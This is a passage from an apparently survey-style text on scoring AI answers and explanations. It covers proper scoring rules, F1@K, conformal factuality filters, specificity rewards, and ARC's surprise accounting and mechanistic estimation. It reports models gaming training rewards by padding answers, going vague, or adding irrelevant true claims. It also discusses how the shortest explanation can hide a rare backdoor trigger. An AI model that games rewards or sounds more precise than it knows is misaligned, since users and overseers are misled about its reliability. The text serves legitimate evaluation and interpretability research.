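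Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two statements Anthropic made about its threshold for AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 9 November, in the document accompanying its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On 10 November, in a securities filing, it said the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. A customer who read only the first would not have learned that Anthropic was about to declare the threshold met.

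## Scoring answers and forecasts for content as well as truth

Anthropic's survey treated any estimate from 0 to 50 percent as "unlikely". An answer that loose is hard to get wrong, so a score for accuracy alone would favour it over a precise one. Forecasting researchers have long had ways to score both how informative an answer is and whether it is true, and language model developers have recently added several more.

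### Calibrated forecasts that say nothing

Suppose one in ten of the tasks a company gives its AI agents ends in a serious error. A forecaster who always predicts success is right 90 percent of the time. One who gives every task a 10 percent chance of error is perfectly calibrated, because errors happen exactly as often as stated. Neither forecaster helps a manager choose which tasks to check.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed that it splits into three parts:

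Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The scorer first groups all tasks that received the same forecast. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and the share of its tasks that went wrong. Resolution is the average squared gap between that share and the overall base rate. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so here it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for every forecaster.

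The table compares four forecasters on 100 tasks with ten errors. The two in the middle rows flag the same 20 tasks as risky, and eight of the ten errors occur in those tasks.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 40% for the risky tasks, 2.5% for the rest | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0675 |
| 70% for the risky tasks, 0% for the rest | 0.0185 | 0.0225 | 0.086 |
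| 100% for the ten errors, 0% for the rest | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

The forecaster who says 70 percent is badly overconfident but still scores slightly better than the one who always states the base rate. This overconfidence is also easier to fix, because a manager who has seen the record can read "70 percent" as 40 percent. No adjustment can extract information from a forecast that never changes.

### One birth year, three answers

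When a question has many possible answers, a speaker can also choose how specific to be. Suppose a user asks a model when an obscure painter was born. Beforehand, the user considers every year from 1901 to 2000 equally likely. The model assigns probability 0.4 to 1912, 0.8 to the decade from 1905 to 1914, and 1 to the century. The content of each answer is minus log₂ of the user's prior probability for it, as before.

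| Answer | Probability | Content in bits | Probability × content | Same, minus 2 points for an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 0.4 | 6.64 | 2.66 | 1.46 |
| 1905 to 1914 | 0.8 | 3.32 | 2.66 | 2.26 |
| 1901 to 2000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The century scores highest on accuracy and the year on content. Multiplying each answer's accuracy by its content gives the average number of true bits the user receives. The year and the decade tie on this measure, because the decade is twice as likely to be right but has half the content.

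The tie assumes that a wrong answer is no worse than an empty one. With a penalty of 2 points per error, answering with the decade scores highest, and it stays ahead until the penalty reaches about 13 points. Above that, the century is the best answer, just as a harsh enough penalty made abstention the best policy on factual questions. The size of the penalty should depend on what the user will do with the answer, so it should be different for a visitor writing a museum label and a lawyer settling an inheritance.

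### Levi's price for boldness

The philosopher Isaac Levi developed a theory of such choices in *Gambling with Truth* (1967). He thought that inquirers want both to avoid error and to relieve their ignorance, and that neither aim reduces to the other. In his theory, an answer's value therefore depends on both its truth and its content, but no false answer may be worth more than a true one.

Levi measured content by the share of possibilities that an answer excludes, not in bits. Apart from a constant, the expected value of an answer is then

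probability of the answer − *q* × share of the possibilities it leaves open,

where *q* is a number between 0 and 1 that Levi later called the index of boldness. Both terms are sums over the individual possibilities, so the inquirer can decide about each year separately, and should keep it if its probability is at least *q* times its share.

In the example, each year's share is 0.01. Suppose the model spreads its remaining probability evenly, so that each of the other nine years in the decade gets about 0.044 and each year outside it about 0.002. At the boldest setting, *q* = 1, the inquirer keeps every year with a probability of at least 0.01, which is the whole decade. The answer stays the same until *q* falls below 0.22, when the inquirer keeps the entire century and so suspends judgement. Answering "1912" would require a *q* above 4.4, which Levi does not allow.

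Levi also asked inquirers to decide in advance which possible answers they want to choose between. This keeps irrelevant detail from raising an answer's score. The painter's fondness for cats may be surprising and true, but it doesn't distinguish one birth year from another, so it adds nothing. The list of possible answers can still be manipulated, however. If the question is only whether the painter was born before 1950, "1912" and "1905 to 1914" count as the same answer, and the first gets no credit for being more precise.

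### How precise people want estimates to be

In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), the psychologist Ilan Yaniv and the statistician Dean Foster showed people two interval estimates of a quantity, along with its true value, and asked which estimate was better. People often chose a narrow interval that just missed the true value over a wide one that contained it.

A simple formula described these choices well. It adds a penalty for error, measured in units of the interval's width, to a penalty for width:

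distance from the truth to the midpoint ÷ width + weight × ln(width)

Suppose the painter was born in 1915 and the weight is 1. The decade misses by a year and gets a penalty of 2.85. "1912" gets 3.0, and the century, the only true answer, gets 4.96. Levi would have ranked the century first because his theory treats near misses like any other error. A user who plans to search parish registers would probably agree with Yaniv and Foster's participants, but someone who needs to know whether a dose is below a lethal limit should agree with Levi.

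The formula does penalize false precision when the answer is far off. If the painter was born in 1925, the penalty for "1912" rises to 13, while the decade's is 3.85. But people who rate an answer usually don't know the truth. If they also prefer narrow estimates, a model trained on their ratings could learn to sound more exact than its knowledge justifies. People seem to do this too. In a second paper, from 1997, Yaniv and Foster asked people for intervals that would contain the truth 95 percent of the time, and fewer than half of the intervals contained it.

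### Scoring the whole distribution

The rules so far score a single answer, so the model has to choose how specific to be. The user could instead ask for a probability for every year and score the whole list. This works only if the scoring rule gives the model no incentive to report probabilities other than its own. A scoring rule is *proper* if honest probabilities give the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives a worse one.

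Not every sensible-looking rule qualifies. Suppose a forecaster earns the probability they gave to whatever happened. Someone who thinks rain is 60 percent likely earns 0.52 on average by saying so, but 0.60 by saying "100 percent". The Brier score removes this incentive. If the true belief is *p* and the report is *r*, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

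which is lowest when *r* equals *p*.

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, and it measures success in bits. For the painter, it is log₂(p/0.01), where p is the probability the model gave to the true year and 0.01 is the probability the user started with. The table shows the average score of five possible reports, assuming the model's real beliefs are those described above and are well calibrated.

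| Report | Average score in bits |
|---|---|
| Every year equally likely | 0 |
| 0.8 spread evenly over the decade, the rest evenly outside | 1.97 |
| The model's real beliefs | 2.56 |
| 0.95 on 1912, the rest spread evenly | 0.04 |
| 0.99 on 1912, the rest spread evenly | −1.33 |

The score doesn't need a separate term for content. A vague report scores low because it puts little probability on the true year, and a falsely precise one loses almost everything or worse. The model can also report both the decade and its suspicion about 1912, which scores 0.59 bits more than the decade alone.

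A change of baseline also causes fewer problems for the logarithmic score. Suppose the scorer assumes beforehand that the painter could have been born in any year from 1001 to 2000. Every answer in the earlier table, including the century, then gains 3.32 bits of content. With 2 points off for an error, the century now averages 3.32 and "1912" only 2.79, so their order reverses. Under the logarithmic score, every report in the table gains 3.32 bits, so the differences between them stay the same. A developer could still make a single published score look impressive by choosing an uninformed baseline, but that would not change the difference between two models' scores on the same questions.

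Under the logarithmic score, a model that gives zero probability to the truth loses infinitely many points, and a near miss earns no credit. The larger problem is that the method requires an agreed list of possible answers and a probability for each, so it suits forecasting tournaments and multiple-choice tests but not a page of prose.

### Counting correct claims against a quota

Biographies and other long answers have no such list, so researchers count claims. Factual precision alone rewards a model for writing one safe sentence. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, combine it with a measure of quantity. If *S* of a response's *T* claims have support, and a complete response should contain *K* supported claims, then

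precision = *S*/*T* and recall = *S*/*K*, or 1 if *S* is greater than *K*.

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. With *K* = 20, a response with two claims, both correct, scores 0.18, and a response with 15 correct claims out of 20 scores 0.75.

Until a response reaches *K* supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2*S*/(*T* + *K*). Adding a claim then raises the expected score whenever its probability of being correct is more than half the current score. A response that scores 0.6 would gain from any claim with more than a 30 percent chance of being correct, so F1@K can reward statements that are probably false. After the response reaches *K* supported claims, another claim helps only if it is more likely to be correct than the response's existing claims are on average. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues,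 2025) found that longer responses have lower precision, mainly because models exhaust their reliable knowledge.

*K* has no natural value. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in the responses of all the models compared, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. Suppose one model writes 10 claims, all correct, and another writes 40, of which 24 are correct. They score 1.0 and 0.75 with *K* = 10, but 0.4 and 0.6 with *K* = 40. Adding a few models that make many claims to the comparison could therefore change which of these two scores higher.

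A change in the formula can matter as much. *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) trains models to reach a high F1@100, but its recall counts all claims, supported or not. A response with 100 claims, half of them unsupported, scores 0.67 under that definition and 0.5 under Song and colleagues'.

F1@K also gives obvious and hard facts equal credit. Song and colleagues found that SAFE, an earlier program for splitting text into claims, produced items such as "3.2 is a number" and split one sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place." Human judges preferred the claims from Song and colleagues' program in 93 percent of comparisons. A better splitter removes some accidental padding, but a model can still fill its quota with easy facts unless a filter like Core weighs them.

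The quota is unnecessary when somebody can list what the answer should contain. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) give a model a set of claims and ask it to write a text that includes all of them and adds nothing. Recall is the share of the listed claims that appear, and padding lowers precision even if it is true. In over 70 percent of these texts, the leading models they tested still left something out or added something. Their training raised the F1 score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 69.1 to 91.0 percent. This scoring works for rewriting or reporting known results, but not for questions whose answer nobody has written down.

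### Rewards for detail and relevance

Developers who use these measures as training rewards soon discover what the measures omit. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes models that learned to avoid errors by giving brief, uninformative answers, and reports that pushing them to include more information made them much less accurate.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) describe the opposite problem, answers that are true and detailed but stray from the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in their early experiments said he was an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. They point out that a model could score very well for both truth and detail by reciting the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

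Their reward therefore has up to three terms: factual precision, the logarithm of the number of supported claims, and a bonus if another model picks the answer over one from the original model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with different combinations of these terms. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o, as judge, picked the trained model's answer over the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
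|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, ten times that weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the best precision also made more supported claims than most of the others, but it had the worst win rate. It added true general statements that had little to do with the question. Anyone who looked only at precision and detail would have chosen this model.

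These gains may also be hard to reproduce. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt five training methods, including this one, and compared them on the same tests. Apart from two results on long answers, no method significantly improved on the untrained model. They could run only a tenth of the original training for Chen and colleagues' method, so their result doesn't refute the published one. In their version, 36 percent of the biographies contained true but irrelevant claims. When they removed irrelevant claims from the count, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers. Changing the evidence source, *K* or the AI judge affected the scores more than any of the training methods did.

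A measure of precision can also include relevance. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied models trained with rubrics, which are checklists of points that a good answer should cover. Rewarding coverage alone produced long answers with unnecessary or false material, and on medical questions judges preferred these to the original model's answers only 10.6 percent of the time. Adding a reward for precision, which required each part of an answer to be both correct and necessary, raised the win rate to 68.0 percent, with shorter answers and similar coverage.

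### Deleting claims until the rest are probably true

Instead of trading truth against content, a developer can fix the required level of truth and keep as much content as possible. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, do this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to set a threshold with a guaranteed success rate:

1. A program splits each answer into claims and scores its confidence in them, for example by counting how many of five other answers to the same question repeat each claim.
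2. People check the claims in the answers to *n* calibration questions. For each question, the researchers find the lowest cut-off at which every remaining claim is correct.
3. They sort the *n* cut-offs and, for a target of 80 percent, take the one in position 0.8 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. With 50 questions, this is the 41st.
4. For each new question, the program deletes the claims that score below that cut-off.

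If the new questions resemble the calibration questions, the claims left in an answer will all be correct at least 80 percent of the time. For biographies written by GPT-4, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of entirely correct answers from about 25 to 80 percent while keeping around half of the claims.

The proof requires that the program can always reach an answer that cannot be wrong, which it does by deleting every claim. "Every remaining claim is correct" is then vacuously true in the strict sense, because no claims remain. Few answers in Mohri and Hashimoto's experiment were nearly empty, but a stricter target can make such answers more common.

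In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) had GPT-6 Luna search Wikipedia, write an answer and filter it with a target of 95 percent. On 60 questions that people had typed into Google, only 17 percent of the filtered answers contained anything, and 89 percent of those were fully supported. Counting the empty answers as correct brings the success rate to about 98 percent. But the share of questions that received a fully supported answer fell from 65 percent before filtering to about 15 percent afterwards.

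The small calibration set is part of the reason. With 30 questions and a target of 95 percent, the formula selects the highest of the 30 cut-offs, so one confident error can determine how much the filter deletes from every later answer. The filter deleted less on other datasets, and it left at least some content in 51 percent of the answers to trivia questions. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), an earlier study of multi-step searches, reports that as few as 78 and 72 percent of the non-empty answers were fully supported in two of its settings.

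Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, propose reporting the share of answers that are not empty and the success rate among those. A model could do well on both measures by including one obvious fact in every answer, such as "the painter was a person", which would survive any filter. Such an answer would fail their third measure, which is whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question. They also show that the factuality guarantee fails when the calibration answers come from a different model, or when the new answers contain more plausible falsehoods than the calibration answers. Adding such falsehoods to the calibration set restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty.

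### Making the answer vaguer instead

An answer such as "1912" contains only one claim, so deleting that claim leaves nothing. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, replace such an answer with a less specific one. They sample 100 answers to a question, start with the most common, and add similar answers to form larger and larger sets. GPT-4o then writes a claim that covers each set. Calibration determines how large the set must be for the claims to be true as often as required. In one example, the model first places a singer's birth in Kyiv, which is wrong, then in a major cultural centre of central or eastern Ukraine, also wrong, and finally in a major cultural centre of Ukraine, which is right.

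In the painter example, a higher target forces the model to give a less specific answer. At 80 percent, the most specific acceptable answer is the decade, which has 3.32 bits of information. At 90 percent, the model has to add 45 years to the decade, and the resulting 55-year range has only 0.86 bits. At 100 percent, it has to give the whole century.

With this method, a small open model achieved a higher rate of true answers than GPT-4o on SimpleQA, the short factual questions described earlier. This doesn't mean the small model knew more, because Jiang and colleagues had adjusted the grading to count a vague answer as true if it was consistent with the exact one, and GPT-4o's answers were more specific. They also measured informativeness, as minus the logarithm of how predictable each answer was from the question, and it fell steadily as the truth rate rose. Reporting both numbers makes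 the comparison fair, whereas a user who sees only the truth rate could easily mistake vagueness for knowledge. The method resists padding because it replaces a claim instead of adding to it.

### Training a model to be specific

*InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) rewards specificity. For each training question, it arranges the correct answers in levels, from most to least specific. For Barack Obama's birthplace, level 1 is the hospital, level 2 is Honolulu and level 3 is the United States. A correct answer at level *j* scores 1/√*j*, so the three levels score 1, 0.71 and 0.58. Abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −1.

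Before this stage, Cohen and colleagues teach the model to answer one level more specifically than it would have, and to say "I don't know" when its answer was wrong. After the full training, Llama-3.1-8B's score for informativeness on one test rose from 53.4 to 64.2. Its answers to other factual questions also became more reliable, mostly because it attempted fewer questions. On the Google questions, the share of its answers that were correct rose from 28.9 to 61.7 percent, but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 28.9 to 21.5 percent. These figures imply that it attempted only about 35 percent of the questions and lost about a quarter of its correct answers. Cohen and colleagues describe the losses across their tests as minor, which seems to understate this one.

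The painter example shows a weakness in the reward. If a dataset listed the year, the decade and the century as levels 1, 2 and 3, the average rewards would be −0.20, 0.37 and 0.58. The model would do best by naming the century, although the user already knew it. This happens because every correct answer earns something, even one with zero bits. Whoever builds the dataset also decides how many levels to list, and inserting a level between the year and the decade would reduce the decade's reward without changing the information the user gets from it. Basing the reward on content in bits would solve both problems but would require a prior for every question.

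Training for specificity may also encourage padding. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of the trained models' errors and found that in 13 percent, the answer was much longer than the original model's. They suspect the models learned to treat length as a sign of informativeness.

A model can also be both specific and honest by giving an exact answer and stating how sure it is. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sample several answers to each question, measure how often the answers contradict one another, and train the model to add a matching hedge, from "impossible" to "certain". One 13-billion-parameter model improved from 0.52 to 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 means the hedges are unrelated to the model's consistency and 1 means they match it perfectly. Its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

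The hedges reflect the model's consistency, so if a model always repeats the same mistake, its answer will still be worded as certain. They also convey the probability without the baseline, which is how likely the answer seemed before the user asked. In Eikema and colleagues' scale, a confidence of 0.4 corresponds to "somewhat doubtful". A user who reads "it is somewhat doubtful that the painter was born in 1912" would probably rule out that year, although the model's confidence in it is 40 times the probability the user gave it before asking.

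## Scoring explanations by their length and what they leave unexplained

Researchers have tried scoring explanations of a neural network by their length together with how much they leave unexplained, because there is no record of why the network gives its answers to check an explanation against. A score based only on fit would reward a list of every input with the network's output, which fits perfectly but explains nothing. A score based only on avoiding errors would reward an explanation that predicts nothing, since it is never wrong.

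### Proofs that guarantee between 0 and 99.92 percent

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They then looked for proofs that each one is right at least a certain share of the time.

Two such proofs need no insight into the network. The null proof gives a lower bound of 0 percent on accuracy, which takes no work and holds for every network. The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and counts the correct answers. Its result is exact, but the work grows 64-fold with each extra number in the input.

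To find proofs between these extremes, the researchers worked out what the networks do. Each network attends far more to larger numbers (about 3.4 times as much to 41 as to 40) and copies what it attends to. The researchers turned this account into 102 ways of constructing a proof. For any part of the network the account doesn't cover, the proof has to assume the values that would lower accuracy most. A mistaken account can therefore weaken the guarantee but can't make it false.

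| Proof | Computer operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null | almost none | 0% | not reported |
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Quadratic | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The accuracies are averages over the 151 networks, and the other figures are rounded to powers of two. "Cubic" means the work grows with the cube of how many different numbers can appear, which is 64 here. The last column gives the number of values somebody would still have to measure to know the network's behaviour, even if the account of its structure were right. For brute force, these values are the scores for each of the 64 possible answers on each of the 16.8 million inputs.

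The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It uses the fact that if one of these networks is right on the simplest inputs, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it is also right on the inputs that mix them.

Proofs that take less computation guarantee much less, and how much less depends on what the researchers understand about the network. Suppose a network's margin for the right answer is the sum of two parts that depend on the same number. The parts are 10 and 0 when that number is low, and 0 and 10 when it is high, so the margin is always 10. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gives a bound of 0, because it combines two worst cases that can't occur together. Moving the average of one part into the other before taking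 the worst cases brings the bound back to 10. This trick raised the accuracy guaranteed by the sub-cubic proof from 34.9 to 70.2 percent with about the same amount of computation. One strategy that lacked a similar trick elsewhere guaranteed only 0.0003 percent, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs, even though the networks are almost always right.

Small errors were the main obstacle in these one-layer networks. A single component dominates the networks' attention and is about 620 times as large as the next one. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix behind it and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee trivial.

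### Estimates instead of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, funded this work but concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) explains that a proof has to allow for every way parts of a network might interact, and that it is hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are 0s, although there is no known reason to expect otherwise.

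The Center therefore studies *heuristic explanations*, which give a best guess on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what somebody has pointed out. For the digits of π, the best guess is that a given digit appears one tenth of the time. For the networks that pick the largest number, the estimate from a heuristic explanation was much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were.

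A heuristic estimate can be more precise than a proof, but later findings can overturn it. A proof that accuracy is at least 70 percent stays valid whatever anyone later discovers about the network, while an estimate of 99 percent may have to change if someone points out structure it ignored. Because a heuristic explanation can be wrong, its score has to count its assumptions as well as its failures to predict.

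### The circuit that always outputs TRUE

The Center's score is *surprise accounting*:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

An explanation's score is the surprise of the explanation plus the surprise of the behaviour, both in bits, and a lower total is better. The surprise of the explanation counts the facts it relies on that could easily have been otherwise. The surprise of the behaviour is minus log₂ of its probability given the explanation, so it measures how much of the behaviour's content is left unexplained.

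The Center illustrates this with a circuit made of AND, OR and NOT gates. Eight true-or-false inputs feed two halves of seven gates each, and a final OR gate joins the halves. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. The explanation develops in stages:

1. With no explanation, each output is like a coin toss that happened to come up TRUE, which makes 256 bits.
2. The final gate is an OR. It could have been an AND, so noticing this costs 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each of the 256 outputs now has only log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, of surprise.
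3. The NOT gates follow a pattern. Each wire in one half has a partner in the other. In the first layer exactly one of the two partners has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both do or neither does. There are 15 pairs, at 1 bit each. The pattern makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of TRUE to 78.1 percent.
4. Wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR. This costs 7 more bits, for seven pairs. One half is now exactly the negation of the other, and "X or not X" is always true, so no surprise remains.

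| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| A list of all 256 outputs | 256 | 0 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Final OR gate and NOT pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Full pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The row for the list of outputs follows from the Center's rule, because each of the 256 entries could have been different, but it is not in the Center's example. The empty explanation and the complete restatement therefore get the same bad score. The NOT pattern takes 15 bits to state and saves only 15.08, so a researcher who stopped when progress slowed would have missed the discovery that explains everything.

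The rule also suggests when to stop looking. There is no reason to expect a better explanation once the total is about equal to the number of bits of selection that went into producing the behaviour. Here the designer drew one half of the circuit at random and then had to make 23 two-way choices correctly for the circuit to always output TRUE. Where a network has only memorised facts, a lookup table may be the best explanation, and it is acceptable under surprise accounting if nothing scores lower. By the same rule, if an alignment map is flexible enough to fit any algorithm to any network, everything it learned in training should count towards the explanation's total.

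### How many bits a discovery costs

The OR gate takes only 1 bit to describe because the Center assumed that every gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR. Jacob Hilton, the Center's vice-president of research, concedes that this reference class is somewhat arbitrary and that the problem is unsolved. If all 16 possible two-input gates were equally likely, the OR gate and each of the seven matched pairs would take 4 bits, and the full explanation would total 47 bits instead of 23. That is still far below 256, but when totals are closer, the choice of reference class could change which explanation scores better. There is no agreed list of what a language model's parts could have been, so scoring an explanation of one raises the same difficulty as finding a prior for "this model is safe to deploy".

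The formula resembles an older principle, *minimum description length*, which chooses the model that minimises the combined length of the model's description and the data's description given the model. For the circuit's 256 outputs, it would choose a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. That summarises the outputs in very few bits, but it doesn't explain why the original circuit, with all its gates, produces them. Surprise accounting keeps the original circuit and credits an explanation only for what follows from that circuit's structure.

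### A list of virtues instead of a total

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compare explanations by a list of virtues drawn from the philosophy of science. They start from a case in which two research groups studied the same task and proposed mechanisms that seemed valid but contradicted each other. Their list includes:

- *accuracy*, the probability of the observed data given the explanation;
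- *fruitfulness*, the probability of data that nobody had when they devised the explanation;
- *co-explanation*, how much better the explanation predicts several observations together than one at a time;
- *falsifiability*, which the null proof lacks;
- *simplicity*, which could mean the number of things the explanation assumes, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that generates it.

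Another virtue, from the physicist David Deutsch, is being *hard to vary*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation as hard to vary if no small edit would increase its log-accuracy minus its complexity. With complexity measured in bits, this is almost exactly the negative of the total surprise, so surprise accounting already combines accuracy, simplicity and being hard to vary. It doesn't include fruitfulness, which matters a great deal for safety because nobody may have tried the dangerous inputs. The example avoids this problem because the circuit has only 256 inputs.

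A list of virtues does not determine how much accuracy a gain in simplicity is worth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate four interpretability methods and consider compact proofs promising because these proofs take so many of the virtues into account. The ratings are judgements, and Jaburi had contributed a proof to the paper by Gross and colleagues. But the reasons are easy to follow, since a compact proof makes both an explanation's simplicity and its accuracy measurable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

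They also apply description length to *sparse autoencoders*, which rewrite a network's internal activity as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers usually count the active features. Counting bits instead gave a principled way to choose the size of the dictionary and avoid splitting features needlessly. This is probably the closest bit-counting has come to everyday interpretability work, but it scores a compressed record of the network's activity, and a short record can still leave the network's behaviour unexplained.

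### Short explanations and rare failures

The shortest explanation may omit what a safety researcher most needs to know. Suppose a model behaves well on all but one of about a million inputs. An explanation that treats the exception as chance leaves about 21 bits unexplained, most of which identify the input. If describing the trigger and how the network detects it takes 50 bits, the explanation that ignores the trigger gets the better score.

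The Alignment Research Center proposes to build the explanation while the model trains, so that it accounts for everything training puts into the model, including any hidden trigger. Researchers can also try to explain why catastrophes are rare instead of why average performance is good. *Competing with sampling* (2025), another of the Center's posts, gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that by running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while someone who knew the structure could estimate the probability of each condition separately with about three million runs in all.

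The estimate in that example depends mostly on the assumption that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. How safe it is to rely on such an explanation depends on how thorough the search was for structure that might contradict it.

The Center no longer expects good explanations to be short in the everyday sense. They could be as large and unreadable as the network, because an algorithm, not a person, would use them to estimate how the network behaves. A regulator couldn't check such an explanation by reading it, and would have to rely on the algorithm's record on questions with known answers.

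### Forty bits for ten parameters

The circuit was a designed example, but in January 2026 the Alignment Research Center applied surprise accounting to trained networks in *AlgZoo*, its collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. *AlgZoo* defines "full understanding" as an explanation whose total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the model.

A ten-parameter network takes two numbers and outputs the position of the smaller, making about one error in 13,000. Its behaviour divides into six regions, and in each region its decision depends on a weighted difference between the two numbers. Checking the signs of the parameters and the sizes of four of them took 14 bits, and checking which weight was larger in four of the regions took 4 bits. In the other two regions the weights had to be equal to within one part in 2,048, and checking this took 22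 bits. The total of 40 bits left almost nothing unexplained and plausibly matched the optimisation that training had supplied.

The researchers believe they more or less understand a network with 32 parameters, but not one with 432. In the larger network, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers, they worked out what 5 of the 16 neurons do, and they built a better network by hand using similar ideas. But most of the remaining neurons are densely connected, and the researchers could not use what they knew to estimate the network's accuracy well. In the August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described models with dozens to hundreds of parameters as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

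### Explanations that have to compete with random samples

Because full understanding is so difficult, the Center now mostly uses another test. An explanation should let us estimate a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would, with the same amount of computation. The *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that this is always possible. Under this conjecture, every network design has an estimator that matches random sampling on any network of that design when given a suitable explanation of the network, and that explanation is not much longer than the network itself.

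This test also rules out both an empty explanation, which gives a poor estimate when the network has structure, and checking every input, which takes too long. But *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that the first version had a loophole, because the explanation could simply state the answer. The revised principle requires one explanation to work for randomly chosen questions about the network, so writing down a single number no longer helps.

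The estimator must also be *mechanistic*, meaning that its estimate is deduced from the network's structure. Suppose the known structure suggests an average output of 0, but the output is 1 on each of 100 inputs tried. The estimator may count those 100 outputs, but its estimate for all other inputs must stay at an average of 0 until somebody explains the pattern. Random sampling would give an overall estimate of about 1. The aim is to avoid trusting a model just because it behaved well when observed. However, Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) says that the Center has no clear definition of "mechanistic". Until it has one, researchers will have to judge case by case whether an estimator counts, and the conjecture will be hard to refute.

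The Center has had its clearest success with random networks, which have no learned structure to explain. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with the known distribution of inputs and calculate how each layer changes its averages, correlations and finer details of shape, without running the network. For networks of fixed depth and width *n*, they prove that the best version of this method needs about 1/*n* as much computation as sampling for the same accuracy, if the required accuracy is high enough. The proof covers only some activation functions, but in experiments with a more common one, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient as sampling.

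Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that the method did especially well on rare events. It sometimes estimated a probability to within 30 percent when sampling with a similar amount of computation would have had only about a 1 percent chance of seeing the event even once. For safety, this matters more than reducing computation, because ordinary benchmarks usually miss very rare harms.

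These methods get worse as networks get deeper, and they don't yet work on trained networks, where learned structure makes the finer details matter more. The Center and the competition platform AIcrowd have launched a contest to improve them on random networks. *Low probability estimation* describes earlier experiments on language models with one to four layers, in which methods that used the models' internals beat plain sampling but lost to more sophisticated methods that only ran the models.

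### No score yet for a large model

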